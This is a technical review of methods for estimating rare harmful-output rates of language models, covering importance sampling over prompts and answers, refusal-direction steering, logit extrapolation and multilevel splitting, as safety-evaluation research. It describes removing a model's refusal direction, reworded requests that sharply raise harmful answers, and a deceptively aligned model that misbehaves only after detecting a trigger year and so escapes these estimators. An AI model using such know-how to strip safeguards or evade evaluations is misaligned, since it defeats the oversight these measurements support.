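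Rarer events also require a more accurate proposal. Beh and colleagues study the case where *x* is a vector of independent normal variables and the event is that *x* lies beyond a distant flat boundary. The best normal proposal needs a bounded number of samples however far away the boundary is, but if the proposal leans in slightly the wrong direction, the number grows without bound as the boundary moves away. By their formula, a shifted proposal that is 30 degrees off needs about 20 times as many samples when the event has probability 10⁻⁶, and about 110 times as many at 10⁻⁹.

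A sample size calculated from the variance is often much larger than one calculated from the divergence. To estimate a quantity for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, using tosses of a fair coin, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formulas give about 3,700 samples from the divergence (uncertain by a factor of about 50) and 2.8 million from the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case in which the divergence is finite but the mean squared error is infinite. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also produce infinite variance. With prompts of fixed length and a finite vocabulary, the variance can't be infinite if the proposal covers the event, but it can be large enough to cause the same problems in practice.

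Other measures of distance between target and proposal are less useful here. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived minimum sample sizes from several of them, and the symmetric ones gave weaker bounds. This makes sense because giving too little probability to part of the event harms the estimate far more than giving too much.

Beh and colleagues replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition, stated for a series of problems in which the event may become ever rarer. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if *w*/*P*, computed for an example of the event drawn from the target distribution, becomes negligible compared with *n* with probability approaching 1. In the example with hard and easy hits, *w*/*P* is 5,000 for examples that make up half of the event's probability, so 1,000 draws are too few, even though they give about 100 hits.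 Beh and colleagues prove that, in general, a growing number of hits is necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

Nobody can check this condition from the samples alone, because it also covers examples from the real event that the proposal has not produced.

### A route the proposal never visits

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to certain role-play prompts, which have a total probability of 10⁻⁴, and, for an unrelated reason, to certain prompts in a rare language, which have a total probability of 10⁻⁷. The true rate of harmful answers is about 10⁻⁴. An evaluator who has only noticed the language problem builds a proposal that samples prompts in that language. A tenth of the samples produce harmful answers, each with an importance weight of 10⁻⁶.

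A run of 1,000 draws gives 100 hits and an estimate of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times too low. The effective sample size is 100 and the largest weight is 1% of the total, so neither diagnostic shows a problem. Repeating the run gives the same answer, and a larger run only narrows the error bars around 10⁻⁷.

Giving the role-play prompts a tiny probability under the proposal makes the estimate unbiased again but does not help in practice. If the proposal produces one of them once in 10¹² draws, its weight will be 10⁸. Almost every run would still give an estimate of 10⁻⁷, and the average over all possible runs would be correct only because of runs too rare to occur in practice.

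Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, found this failure in proposals that the standard theory of rare events recommends. That theory tilts the sampling towards the most likely way for the event to happen. In their examples the event can also happen in less likely ways, and estimators that neglected these had variance that fell more slowly than direct sampling's, grew as the event became rarer, or was infinite. They fixed each example by giving the less likely ways explicit weight in the proposal, which requires knowing what those ways are.

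One precaution that takes little extra compute is to draw some of the samples from the target distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from the target, no weight can exceed 10. In 10⁶ draws, about 100,000 would then be ordinary prompts, and about ten of those would hit the role-play route. The estimate would move to about 10⁻⁴, and the discrepancy between the two groups of draws would be obvious. But this protects only against routes that direct sampling could find in 100,000 draws. If the missed route had a probability of 10⁻⁶ instead, those draws would have a 90% chance of missing it, and the estimate would usually be about ten times too low.

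### ITGIS: tilting one token at a time

Wu and Hilton needed proposals that a program could build for thousands of target tokens. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples the prompt's tokens independently, as in the benchmark's distributions, but makes some tokens more likely.

The first step is to score the tokens. The method represents each position in the prompt as a vector with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other vocabulary item, then computes the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to these vectors. Each entry of the gradient linearly approximates how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. Averaging the gradient over many prompts gives a score *s*ᵢ(*v*) for token *v* at position *i*.

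The proposal then changes the original probability *p*ᵢ(*v*) of each token in proportion to

*p*ᵢ(*v*) · exp(*s*ᵢ(*v*)/*T*).

The temperature *T* (separate from the model's sampling temperature) sets the strength of the tilt. A high value leaves the distribution almost unchanged, and a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. Among all proposals with the same KL divergence from the original distribution, the exponential form has the highest average score.

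The proposal depends on the scores, but the scores are averages over prompts drawn from the proposal. ITGIS therefore updates the two in turn over a series of rounds and uses the last proposal for the estimate. Since the tokens are independent, the weight of a prompt is the product over positions of *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ, which can be computed exactly.

For example, suppose each position has 33 equally likely tokens, one with *s*/*T* = 3 and the others with 0. The tilt raises the favoured token's probability from 3.0% to 38.6%. If the event requires this token at each of four positions, its true probability is 1/33⁴, or 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Under the proposal it happens on 2.2% of draws, and each hit has a weight of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. Ten thousand draws give about 220 hits and a relative standard error under 7%, while direct sampling would need over a million draws to get one hit on average.

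This works because each token contributes separately. Suppose instead that the target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. No token is better than any other on average, so the gradient scores give little guidance. Even with better scores, a proposal that samples each position independently would do poorly. If it keeps the 33 tokens equally likely, matches are as rare as before. If it favours one token at both positions, it produces matches of that token but few of the other 32 kinds, which is the missed-route failure again.

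### MHIS: walking through whole prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt at once, using the target logit *M*ₜ(*x*) itself:

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) · exp(*M*ₜ(*x*)/*T*).

Prompts with matching final tokens would now become more likely as pairs. The difficulty is that *q* no longer splits into separate distributions for each position, so a program can't draw from it directly. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the space of prompts, built so that in the long run it visits each prompt with a frequency proportional to *q*(*x*). Each step has four parts:

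1. Pick a position in the current prompt *x* at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to the token at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient suggests will raise the logit. This gives a candidate prompt *x*′.
4. Move to *x*′ with probability min(1, *q*(*x*′)φ(*x*|*x*′) / [*q*(*x*)φ(*x*′|*x*)]), and otherwise stay at *x*. Here φ(*x*′|*x*) is the probability that the earlier parts suggest *x*′ when the walk is at *x*.

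The acceptance rule uses *q* only through the ratio *q*(*x*′)/*q*(*x*), so the unknown normalizing constant of *q* cancels. If *T* = 1, the two prompts are equally likely under *p*, and the suggestion probabilities are the same in both directions, a replacement that raises the logit by 2 is always accepted, and one that lowers it by 2 is accepted 14% of the time. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for text that jailbreaks a model.

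Calculating the weights requires the constant, because *w*(*x*) = *Z* · exp(−*M*ₜ(*x*)/*T*), where *Z* is the average of exp(*M*ₜ(*x*)/*T*) over the target distribution. A common solution is to divide the sum of exp(−*M*ₜ(*x*)/*T*) over the hits by the same sum over all the prompts visited, so that *Z* cancels. But if *T* is so low that every prompt on the walk is a hit, the two sums are equal and the estimate is exactly 1, whatever the true probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that estimates of this form can return 1 with high probability when the sample is too small. *T* therefore has to be chosen carefully, so that the walk spends time on both failing prompts and ordinary ones.

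Successive prompts also differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps contain much less information than a thousand independent draws. The usual effective sample size doesn't account for this correlation. A walk that changes one token at a time may never cross from one group of failing prompts to another if all the prompts in between have low logits.

### Results on the small models

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Alignment Research Center researchers believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and more often respond to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent because it tilts the distribution at each position separately. This explanation fits how the methods work, but the comparison covers only three small models and does not show that interactions between tokens caused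 the difference.

The results also varied a fair amount between the eight prompt distributions, so the ranking by average score is weak guidance for a new kind of prompt. In some distributions, the output clearly depends on interactions between tokens. For example, in the one built from pairs such as "A for American", the natural continuation depends on both the last letter and the word that followed that letter earlier in the prompt.

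Both methods are simple by the standards of the field. The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten them, but it did not try any because it was mainly interested in methods that use the model's activations. A better search could well improve on these scores, which two basic proposals achieved with about 65,000 model calls.

The last line of one of Wu and Hilton's algorithms mistakenly gives the weight as *q*/*p*. The text of the paper correctly gives it as *p*/*q*.

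### Finding failing prompts and training on them

An importance-sampling estimate is positive only if at least one sampled prompt makes the model fail, so the method is at least as hard as red-teaming. In practice it is harder, because a red team can stop at one failing prompt, while an accurate estimate needs samples from every group of failing prompts that contributes substantially to the failure probability.

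Some failures may be very hard to find this way. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well only while it appears to be in training or testing. This model acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the target logit doesn't change at all until that check succeeds, its gradient at ordinary prompts can't guide ITGIS or MHIS toward the failure, and both return an estimate of zero.

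Finding no failures with a proposal is also weaker evidence than finding none with direct sampling. If *n* ordinary prompts produce no failures, the upper bound of about 3/*n* still holds. The same result from an arbitrary proposal gives no such bound, because the proposal may almost never sample the failing prompts. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the target distribution restores a bound, but the bound is ten times weaker, about 30/*n*.

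When the search does succeed, the inputs it finds can be used for adversarial training, the standard way to remove a failure, which trains the model to behave well on inputs where it misbehaved. According to the Alignment Research Center, lowering an importance-sampling estimate by changing the model's weights amounts to adversarial training. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls importance sampling a generalization of adversarial training.

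The mathematics shows what the generalization adds. Suppose the model samples its answers, and let π(*x*) be the elicitation probability of prompt *x*. The estimate is the average of *w*(*x*)π(*x*) over the prompts drawn from the proposal, so its gradient with respect to the model's weights is the average of *w*(*x*) times the gradient of π(*x*). Each training step makes the event less likely on the prompts that the proposal found, as adversarial training does, but gives each prompt an influence proportional to its importance weight. (With greedy decoding, a small change to the model almost never alters π, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Training then needs a smooth substitute, such as the probability of the target token.)

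Whether the weights improve training depends on who writes the prompts. If users' prompts resemble the target distribution, the weights help by concentrating training on the failures users are most likely to meet. But the Alignment Research Center is interested in rare failures partly because they can become common when the inputs change, for instance when someone chooses them deliberately. An attacker can send a failing prompt repeatedly, however improbable it was under the target distribution. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores the weights, may work better against attackers.

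Training on the hits also makes the proposal unreliable for later measurement. In the example with two routes, suppose the developer trains the model on the 100 prompts in the rare language until it no longer fails in that language. The same proposal now gives an estimate of zero, but the true failure rate has only fallen from 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.000 × 10⁻⁴, because the role-play prompts still cause failures. A fair measurement after training needs a new search on the changed model, which may miss the role-play prompts again.

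## Importance sampling over whole responses

When the prompt is fixed and the model samples its answer, the event is a property of the whole answer, such as giving real help with a dangerous request. The goal is to estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, and the proposal is a second model that gives such answers more often. Both models generate one token at a time, so an answer's importance weight is again a product of per-token probability ratios.

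### Why length is the obstacle

As with prompts, the number of samples needed grows roughly as exp(*L*), where *L* is the divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. This divergence adds up from token to token. Suppose it is 0.1 nats per token (the nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms), as when the ideal proposal chooses between two words with equal probability and the actual one chooses them 71% and 29% of the time. Over 500 tokens, the total is 50 nats, which requires roughly exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, samples.

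Direct sampling has a total divergence *L* of 9.2 nats for an event with probability 10⁻⁴ and 13.8 nats for one with probability 10⁻⁶, so a proposal with a larger *L* is worse than no proposal. A budget of 1,000 samples allows an *L* of about 6.9 nats, or 0.014 nats per token for a 500-token answer.

The weights also vary widely. With a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the tokens behave independently, the logarithm of the whole weight has a standard deviation of about 10, so the weights of two typical answers can differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about long outputs in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

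If a model refuses or complies in its first few words, a good proposal only has to change the probabilities of those words. It can sample most of the tokens in a harmful answer from the original model.

### Building an unsafe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues construct the proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and needs no training. To find a "refusal direction", they run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and average the activations for each group at many layers and at the token positions just before the answer. The difference between the two averages at each layer and position is a candidate direction. They use 32 more instructions of each kind to pick one. Removing it should make the model comply with harmful instructions while barely changing its logits on harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse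 harmless ones.

During sampling they subtract part of that direction from the activation *h* at every layer and token:

*h* ← *h* − *λ*(*r*·*h*)*r*.

Here *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *λ* runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the direction removed completely). Raising *λ* makes harmful answers more common, which lowers the variance of the estimate. But it also changes the probabilities of all the other tokens, which makes the importance weights vary more and raises the variance.

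Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured what happens when the push is too strong, using a different family of proposals for insecure code. At the last setting before the estimates became unreliable, all 35 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. At the next, stronger setting, the median error was still only 1.33-fold, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the milder setting, a single program had accounted for 99.1% of that estimate, and the stronger proposal never generated it.

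### Mixing, switching and tuning

Two further settings bring the unsafe copy closer to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token:

*q*(token) = (1 − *α*) · *q*_unsafe(token) + *α* · *p*(token).

No single factor in the weight can then exceed 1/*α*, so one token that the steered model almost never writes can't ruin the estimate. But the factors multiply, so with *α* = 0.2, ten tokens can still produce a weight of 5¹⁰, or about ten million. Drawing a tenth of the answers entirely from the target model, as described for rare prompts, would cap every weight at 10.

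The second setting reduces the effect of response length by having the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and the target model write the rest. Each token after the switch contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight, so it adds nothing to the spread of the weights. At 0.1 nats per token, switching after ten tokens cuts the total divergence for a 500-token response from 50 nats to 1.

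A drawback of switching is that the target model may go back to refusing. Suppose the target begins its answer compliantly once in 100,000 tries and gives a harmful answer in a tenth of those cases, so the event has probability 10⁻⁶. If a proposal writes this opening half the time, each answer that starts with it has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 draws, about 500 answers start that way and about 50 are harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 14%. Direct sampling would need some 53 million rollouts for the same error. If the model always complied after that opening, the relative error from 1,000 draws would be 3%. Switching also can't help with events that depend on something late in the answer.

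Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together, with the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. They draw pilot answers from randomly chosen settings, have the judge score them, and give each candidate setting φ the score

−(1/*k*) Σ *w*(*y*ᵢ) *h*(*y*ᵢ) ln *q*_φ(*y*ᵢ),

where *k* is the number of pilot answers, *w* is the weight of answer *y*ᵢ, and *h* (now the judge's verdict) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The lowest score wins. Apart from constants, the score estimates the divergence *L* from the ideal proposal, so the winner is the setting that should need the fewest samples. One set of pilot answers is enough to compare all the settings, because scoring another setting only takes a pass over text that already exists.

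Only harmful answers count towards the score, so a pilot that misses one form of failure can't penalize a proposal that never produces it. When Reichherzer and colleagues cut their pilot from 32 to 16 answers per setting, two pilots missed an important form of failure, and the 95th-percentile error rose from 1.84-fold to 4.52-fold. Angell and colleagues run the pilot on about 10% of the prompts and use the winning setting for every prompt, so that setting has to be a compromise between prompts that need a strong push and prompts that need a weak one.

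### What the estimator achieved

Angell and colleagues tested the pipeline on the same five models and 313 requests as their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal and compared the weighted estimates with estimates from 10,000 direct rollouts. Most estimates agreed with the direct ones, and the error fell faster than with direct sampling at the same budget. On every model, the tuned proposal also had a lower mean squared error with 500 samples than any untuned steering strength they tried.

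Their headline claim is that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The ratio is based on 1,000 or 500 samples against 10,000 for the direct-sampling reference, and excludes the pilot. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, the reference is expected to contain one hit, which gives it a relative error of about 100%. Agreement with the reference at that probability therefore shows only that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

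A second set of tests used harmless questions that can elicit sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or invented facts. The sycophancy questions state an opinion, for example that the nine-to-five working day is outdated, and ask the model to agree. The others ask about things that don't exist, such as the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus". Each trait had 20 questions, and the tests were run on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steering direction came from the model's answers under two kinds of instruction, one encouraging the trait and one asking for ordinary helpfulness. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer for the trait and for coherence.

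Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than invention in both models, as the theory predicts. These results suggest that the method also works for behaviours other than refusals, but they come from only 40 questions, all chosen because they provoke the behaviour fairly often.

### Rewording the request

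With estimates this cheap, Angell and colleagues could ask how much a request's wording matters. The 25 rewordings per request came from Grok-3, a model from the company xAI, which refused to reword four of the 313 requests, all on biosecurity. The large shift already described for the request about xenophobia was not unusual: estimates often moved by several orders of magnitude between versions of the same request. For another request, about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimates were:

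| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

Direct sampling generally supports the right-hand column. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. So some ordinary rewordings are much more likely than the original to get a harmful answer, and a test that uses one wording per request can miss this.

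The comparison sets the worst of 25 rewordings against the single original request. Even if the original were no different in kind from the rewordings, the worst of the 25 would be more dangerous than the original 25 times out of 26. The result therefore reflects the spread between wordings and doesn't show that rewording tends to make requests more dangerous. The exact size of the result depends on the left-hand column, which nobody has checked.

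### How far down the check reaches

The comparison with direct sampling excludes every request for which the 10,000 direct rollouts produced no harmful answer. This removes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4, including nearly all those with the rarest failures. The lowest remaining direct-sampling estimate is one harmful answer in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, which is 20 million times higher than the figure of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4.

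If that estimate came from 500 samples, the weights of the harmful answers among them add up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the proposal was at least 400 million times as likely as Phi-4 to write each one. The true probability may be that small. But if Phi-4 also gives another kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the proposal almost never produces that kind, the estimate is 200,000 times too low and the sample would not show it. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B only means that none of the answers sampled from the proposal were harmful.

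Two other choices affect the comparison at the smallest reference probabilities. Angell and colleagues raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, so against a reference of 10⁻⁴ no estimate can look more than a hundred times too low. Excluding requests with no direct hits has the opposite effect because it makes the remaining references too high, as the cut-off did in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ that gets a direct hit has a reference of at least 10⁻⁴, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low. The excluded requests could still have been used to check for overestimates, because a probability far above 3 × 10⁻⁴ would be unlikely to produce no hits in 10,000 rollouts.

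Yang and colleagues tested their method on much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their proposal distribution comes from a copy of the model whose weights they trained to make the event more common. The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, using 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 16-fold. Yang and colleagues also point out that steering needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to get when the behaviour is rare.

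### A less favourable re-run

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, re-ran the estimator as a baseline for a competing method. They averaged five runs of 1,024 samples each on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column, calculated for this report from the reference rates, shows the standard error of direct sampling with the same total of 5,120 rollouts.

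| Type of request | Direct rate | Mean estimate | Error | Hit rate of the proposal | Effective sample size | Expected error of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 9% |
| Harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 28% |

In these results, the estimator did worse than plain counting, apparently because the "unsafe" proposal gave harmful answers less often than the original model for two of the three requests. Reweighting therefore added noise without any benefit. The problem looks more like a badly tuned proposal than a flaw in the mathematics, and all three events are common enough to estimate without importance sampling. Still, the estimator's accuracy depends on how well the proposal is tuned. In this case, an evaluator could have spotted the problem from the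 low effective sample sizes.

In an experiment with a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues also lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the samples they had already drawn. The estimator's error was 3% for the original definition and grew to 20%, 36% and 58% as the definition widened. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories, so it had produced too few of the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who revises the definition of harm needs to tune a new proposal.

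Angell and colleagues list further limits. Steering needs access to the model's weights, and the judge can be wrong. They tested only single-turn answers from models that don't reason before answering. They extend the formula to reasoning models by including the reasoning tokens in the weight, but this brings back the length problem. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, a budget of 1,000 samples allows only 0.0014 nats per token. Switching early would keep the weights under control, but the model would then have thousands of tokens to change course.

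### Logit Path Extrapolation

An evaluator who has a less safe version of a model can also do without weights. In a post of May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, build a series of models between the two versions, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend to the safe model. Their safe model is Qwen 3 4B. The less safe one is an "abliterated" copy, meaning one with the refusal direction removed. At each token they blend the two models' logits:

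logits(*α*) = *α* · logits(original) + (1 − *α*) · logits(abliterated).

The blend is the original model at *α* = 1 and the abliterated one at *α* = 0. (This *α* is unrelated to the mixing share above.) The program samples a token from the blend, gives it to both models, and repeats. Goodfire, an AI research company, had earlier used the same idea in the opposite direction, exaggerating the difference between a model before and after a stage of training to elicit rare behaviours.

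What they extrapolate is the logarithm of the compliance rate, the share of answers that comply with the harmful request. It fell along a roughly straight line as *α* rose, as long as the rate was below about 50%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at *α* = 0.95 and go down in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each, until at least half the answers comply.
2. Go back up from there, with a larger fixed number of rollouts at each step (between 13 and 100), and stop when none complies.
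3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates.
4. Read off its value at *α* = 1.

The line can be explained when a single token decides the outcome. Suppose the original model chooses a compliant first word with probability 10⁻⁵ and the abliterated one with probability 0.9. Blending the logits makes the log-odds between the two words linear in *α*, which gives a compliance rate of 12.8% at *α* = 0.3 and 0.94% at *α* = 0.5. Extrapolating a line through the logarithms of these two rates gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at *α* = 1, close to the true 10⁻⁵. A straight line is not guaranteed for whole answers. Reichherzer and colleagues stress that the linear trend is an empirical regularity, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may break in other settings.

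The extrapolation can be badly wrong if the model fails in two ways. Suppose one kind of failure has a rate of 10⁻¹ at *α* = 0.5 and falls to 10⁻⁹ at *α* = 1, while another has a rate of 10⁻³ at *α* = 0.5 and falls only to 10⁻⁵. With 100 rollouts per step, the evaluator sees almost only the first kind, fits a steep line to it, and predicts about 10⁻⁹, when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling has the same problem when it misses a route to failure, and the error can occur even when the line fits the measured points well.

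### What "30 times fewer" measures

The test used the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, with 100,000 rollouts of Qwen 3 4B for each. Pernice and Aranguri took the requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random request that the model complied with above a random one that it never did. Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

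The AUROC therefore measures only how well the method ranks prompts. If every estimate were a thousand times too low, the AUROC would be the same, so it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate. The ranking is useful for deciding which prompts to test on a larger scale. The method also reduces computation by less than 30-fold because each blended rollout runs two models, though the judge does grade 30 times fewer answers.

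Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, which they call the previous state of the art. Their importance sampling baseline used the abliterated model as the proposal for the entire answer, with no mixing, switching or tuning. That baseline does not address the length problem, so the comparison provides little evidence about the pipeline of Angell and colleagues.

### Testing the predicted rates

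Reichherzer and colleagues measured the accuracy of estimated failure rates on coding tasks, using fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model must compare two secret passwords in constant time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. A line fitted to four blended models, with 256 rollouts each, was off by a median factor of 2.11 across 32 rates. Their own method, ALE, was off by a median factor of 1.35. It also used 1,024 judged rollouts, plus additional unjudged ones to decide where to measure.

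ALE gets the slope of the line from one blended model instead of four. For each failing answer, it uses the two models' token probabilities to calculate how quickly the log of that answer's probability changes with the blend. The average of this rate over the failing answers is exactly the slope of the log failure rate at that point. ALE still assumes a straight line when it extrapolates from that point to the safe model.

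Of 41 rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, ALE estimated 37 to within a factor of three of the direct counts. The same experiments tested importance sampling, using the cross-entropy method to choose a proposal from the same blends, but did not reproduce the steering, mixing and switching of Angell and colleagues. On short expressions, where failures take one form, importance sampling was more accurate. Its median error was 1.19-fold, compared with 1.36-fold for ALE.

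Complete functions were harder, because a program can be insecure in several ways. In the three cases where the blended model wrote few or none of the programs behind the real failures, importance sampling was about 63, 18 and 2.6 times too low. ALE was closer in all three, but in its worst case it was still about eight times too low. That case also shows that the event definition matters, because all eight failures in its direct count came from programs that loaded the file safely but did not handle one kind of error. They failed the benchmark's security test without having the vulnerability it was meant to detect.

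## Reaching a rare event through intermediate stages

Splitting uses only the original model, whereas importance sampling and logit extrapolation both need a second model that produces the event fairly often. The evaluator draws ordinary samples, keeps the ones that came closest to the event, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some copies reach the event.

To measure closeness, the evaluator needs a score *S* for every sample, with the event defined as *S* reaching a final level *L*ₖ. Below it the evaluator sets lower levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on. A sample that reaches one level has also reached every level beneath it, so the event's probability is a product of larger ones:

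*P* = Pr[*S* ≥ *L*₁] · Pr[*S* ≥ *L*₂ given *S* ≥ *L*₁] · … · Pr[*S* ≥ *L*ₖ given *S* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁].

The program estimates one factor at a time:

1. Draw *N* samples from the target distribution and score them.
2. Discard the samples below the next level and record the share that survived.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are *N* samples again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of the Metropolis–Hastings kind, rejecting any move that falls below the level.
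5. Return to step 2 with the next level. At the end, multiply the recorded shares.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels from the scores of the current samples. For example, it might place each level at the score that the top tenth of the samples exceed, and stop once that score passes the final level.

### The arithmetic of stages

If the samples at each stage are independent, estimating that stage's probability *p* from *N* samples gives a relative variance of (1 − *p*)/(*Np*). When these variances are small, they roughly add up across stages. For example, an event of probability 10⁻⁶ can be split into six stages of probability 0.1 each. With 1,000 samples per stage, the total relative variance is 6 × 0.9/100 = 0.054, which is a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million rollouts to match the accuracy of these 6,000 samples.

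The number of stages matters less than having several of them. With 6,000 samples in total, the ideal errors for the same event are:

| Stages | Probability of passing each | Samples per stage | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 | 1,290% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 300 | 26% |

The error grows slowly as the event gets rarer. An event of probability 10⁻¹² needs twelve stages with conditional probability 0.1 each, and 1,000 samples per stage would give a relative error of about 33%.

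In practice the samples are not independent, because the ten copies of each survivor are identical until the random walk separates them. If each group of ten counted as one independent sample, the five later stages would each have a relative variance of 0.09 instead of 0.009, and the error would rise from 23% to 68%. Longer walks separate the copies better but take more model calls. Parulekar and Liu note that the idealized method is unbiased, but that guarantee doesn't cover walks too short to spread the copies over the region above the level.

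### A score that rises on the way to the event

Splitting works only if some ordinary samples are measurably closer to the event than others. Image classifiers meet this condition easily. The score can be the logit of the strongest wrong class minus the logit of the right one. It passes zero exactly when the classifier makes a mistake, and a slight change to the pixels usually changes it slightly. Parulekar and Liu credit Webb and colleagues (2019) with applying adaptive splitting to computer-vision models by searching over their inputs. (Their own version searches over a language model's activations.)

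Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be nudged in the same way, but some events still have a natural score. Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts, using a form engineers call subset simulation. For an event such as an extremely long response, each level can require a longer response than the last, and a Metropolis–Hastings walk moves among the prompts that reach it. The evaluator gets a probability estimate and a collection of prompts and responses of increasing severity.

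A behaviour with no partial versions has no intermediate stages for splitting to use. Suppose a model either refuses a request or complies fully, and the judge answers only yes or no. All the ordinary samples score 0, so there is no best tenth to keep. The only level is the event itself, and splitting reduces to direct sampling. Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves only once it detects the year 2032 has the same problem. An evaluator can try a substitute score, such as the probability that the answer opens with a compliant word, but this helps only if the score rises before the event happens.

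Even a score that does rise can steer samples away from the event. Imagine that a judge rates answers from 0 to 10 and the event is a rating of 10. Rambling answers often get 5 or 6 but never more. Curt answers make up one in 10,000, and one in a hundred of those gets a 10, so the event has probability 10⁻⁶. About 90% of runs that start with 1,000 samples contain no curt answer. In those runs, the scores climb to 6 on rambling answers and stall there unless the random walk turns a rambling answer into a curt one. Splitting can therefore miss a way of reaching the event, just as sampling from a badly chosen proposal can.

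### Splitting answers as the model writes them

A language model writes one token at a time, so an evaluator can also split by position in the text, copying promising beginnings and dropping others. Sequential Monte Carlo methods do this by extending a population of partial answers together, weighting each one, and periodically resampling so that beginnings with higher weights get more continuations.

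The weights must reflect where a beginning is likely to lead, because a judge usually needs the whole answer. For this, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train twist functions. A twist function takes a partial answer and estimates the expected value of the final score. For a yes-or-no event, that is the probability ψ that this beginning will end in the event. The program then samples the next token in proportion to

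(the model's probability of the token) × ψ(the text including that token).

Suppose the model opens with a compliant phrase once in 1,000 tries, and gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times after that phrase. The perfect ψ is 10⁻⁶ before the phrase and 10⁻³ after it. The twisted probability of the phrase is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³/10⁻⁶ = 1, so every sample opens with it. By the same rule, every sample ends in a harmful answer. Perfect twists therefore reproduce the zero-variance distribution. Learned twists only approximate it, and the importance weights correct for the difference.

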